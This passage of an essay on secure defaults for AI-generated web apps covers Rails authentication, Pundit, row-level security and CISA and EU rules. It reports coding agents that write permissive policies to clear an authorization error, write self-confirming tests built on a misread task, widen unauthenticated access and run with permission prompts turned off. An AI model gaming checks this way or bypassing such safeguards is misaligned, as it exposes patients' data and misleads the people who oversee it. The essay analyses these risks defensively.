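The command writes models for users and sessions, pages for logging in and resetting a password, and a login check that every ordinary controller inherits. Visitors must log in to see a page unless its controller contains a line such as `allow_unauthenticated_access only: :index`, which a reviewer can search for. The generated code stores passwords as hashes. It also limits repeated login attempts, which none of the 12 applications in Ong and Vikati's security study did.

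The authentication generator doesn't change the scaffold's lookup, so a patient who logs in can still open somebody else's appointment. The application can now identify the patient, but the `appointments` table has no column for the account that each appointment belongs to. Somebody has to add that column, link the two models and change the lookup to start from `Current.user`, the generator's name for the logged-in user.

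The manager may find this harder to notice than having no login at all. A site that asks for a password looks private.

### Demanding a policy and judging it

PentesterLab (2026) argues that competent Rails teams leak records because their code fetches a record and then relies on someone remembering to add the access check on every new page and export. It recommends restructuring the code so that the insecure version is harder to write.

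Pundit, the access-control library that agents often chose in Ong's Rails project, can do part of this. With one line in the base controller, `after_action :verify_authorized`, Rails raises an error whenever an action finishes without calling Pundit to check permission. An agent that copied the bare lookup into a prescriptions page would get an error instead of a working page. Because the check runs after the action's own code, it can stop a private page from reaching the browser but can't restore an appointment that the action has deleted. Pundit's documentation presents the check as a development aid, not a safety barrier. Row-level security acts earlier, because the database never returns rows the user isn't allowed to see.

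Both mechanisms can insist that somebody write a policy. Neither can tell these two apart:

```ruby
def show? = user.present?          # anyone who has logged in
def show? = record.user == user    # only the patient concerned
```

Pundit accepts either one, just as Postgres accepts a policy that is always true. An agent trying to clear the error has a reason to write the shorter of the two.

Google's types avoid this difficulty because the correct way to escape a string is the same in every application, so a library only needs to verify that the string went through the escaping function. A library could also verify that an appointment went through some permission check, but it can't verify that the check enforces the right rules, because those rules come from the clinic.

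A test can supply the comparison:

```ruby
test "a patient cannot open another patient's appointment" do
  sign_in_as users(:ito)
  get appointment_url(appointments(:chen))
  assert_response :not_found
end
```

If the agent later loosens the policy, this test fails. The test helps only if someone who knows the clinic decides what result it should expect. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex's own tests passed because they were based on its misreading of the task. An agent could similarly write a policy that wrongly lets all patients see the whole diary, and a test that confirms it. The manager could cover the main case without reading code by writing down who may see what, then logging in as two invented patients and trying each one's web addresses from the other's account.

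### Who has to supply the default

Lovable, Replit and Wix have all answered reports of exposed data by pointing to their customers' choices. Public authorities, by contrast, have been placing more responsibility on software makers. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which they expanded that October. The agencies ask software makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and to ship products with the important protections already on, at no extra charge. Makers have traditionally published hardening guides that explain how to secure a product. CISA wants them to publish "loosening guides" instead, which explain the risk of turning off each protection. Companies are not legally required to follow this guidance.

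The EU's Cyber Resilience Act legally requires makers to sell products with digital elements in a secure default configuration, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024. As adopted, it requires makers to report exploited flaws from September 11, 2026, but the requirement for secure defaults applies only from December 11, 2027.

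Even then, the Act may not cover the clinic's site. It applies mainly to hardware and software that a maker places on the market, and it excludes websites that don't support such a product. A hosted website builder is probably excluded too, though that could depend on how a company packages it. The Act is more likely to cover an app that patients download to their phones.

An older EU law does apply to a European clinic. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has required organisations to ensure that, by default, personal data isn't accessible to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. That duty falls on the organisation that decides how to use the data, here the clinic, which gives the platforms' position some legal support. Still, it is odd that the clearest legal duty to have safe defaults falls on a clinic whose manager has never heard of them,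 while the company that sets them may have no equivalent duty.

Supabase seems to have settled on a more sensible division, in which customers write the access policies and the platform keeps tables closed until they do. When the manager clicks to publish, the platform can also display the plain question "Who should be able to see this?", so that the manager would decide who has access instead of unknowingly leaving it unset.

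### The price of strictness

Stricter defaults can break software that would otherwise work. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a model received detailed security requirements before building 28 small backends. The number of working backends fell from 26 to 21. The share of those that withstood every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Four of the six newly failing backends failed only because their code was stricter than the tests allowed. One required a password of at least eight characters when the test used `pass1`, and another rejected a request because it contained an extra field.

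The sample is small, and the study's author built the tool that supplied the requirements. It's also fair to blame the tests, since refusing `pass1` is good behaviour. The clinic would face the same problem with real software if its telephone booking system had always sent an extra field, because a stricter version of the site would reject those bookings. Supabase risked breaking old scripts in much the same way when it withdrew automatic grants.

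People respond to that kind of failure by switching the protection off, and they often switch off more than they need to. Each of the agents in Dhuri's study has a single option that turns off its permission prompts, and two of the options contain the word "dangerously". Dhuri used these options to test the rules file on its own, but a developer tired of approving commands can turn the prompts off just as quickly. In the clinic's application, an agent making the opening hours public could put `allow_unauthenticated_access` in the base controller instead of the one page that needs it. The opening hours would then be visible without a login, but so would every page that relied on the inherited login check.

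Google keeps exceptions narrow and has a specialist approve them, which takes a lot of work even for a company with a security team. The clinic could do something similar by having GitHub block any change that adds `allow_unauthenticated_access`, `html_safe` or a grant to `anon` until a named person approves it. That person would have only a few lines to read at a time. This fails if the agent's own account can give the approval, or if the only person available is a manager who approves any change that makes the error go away.
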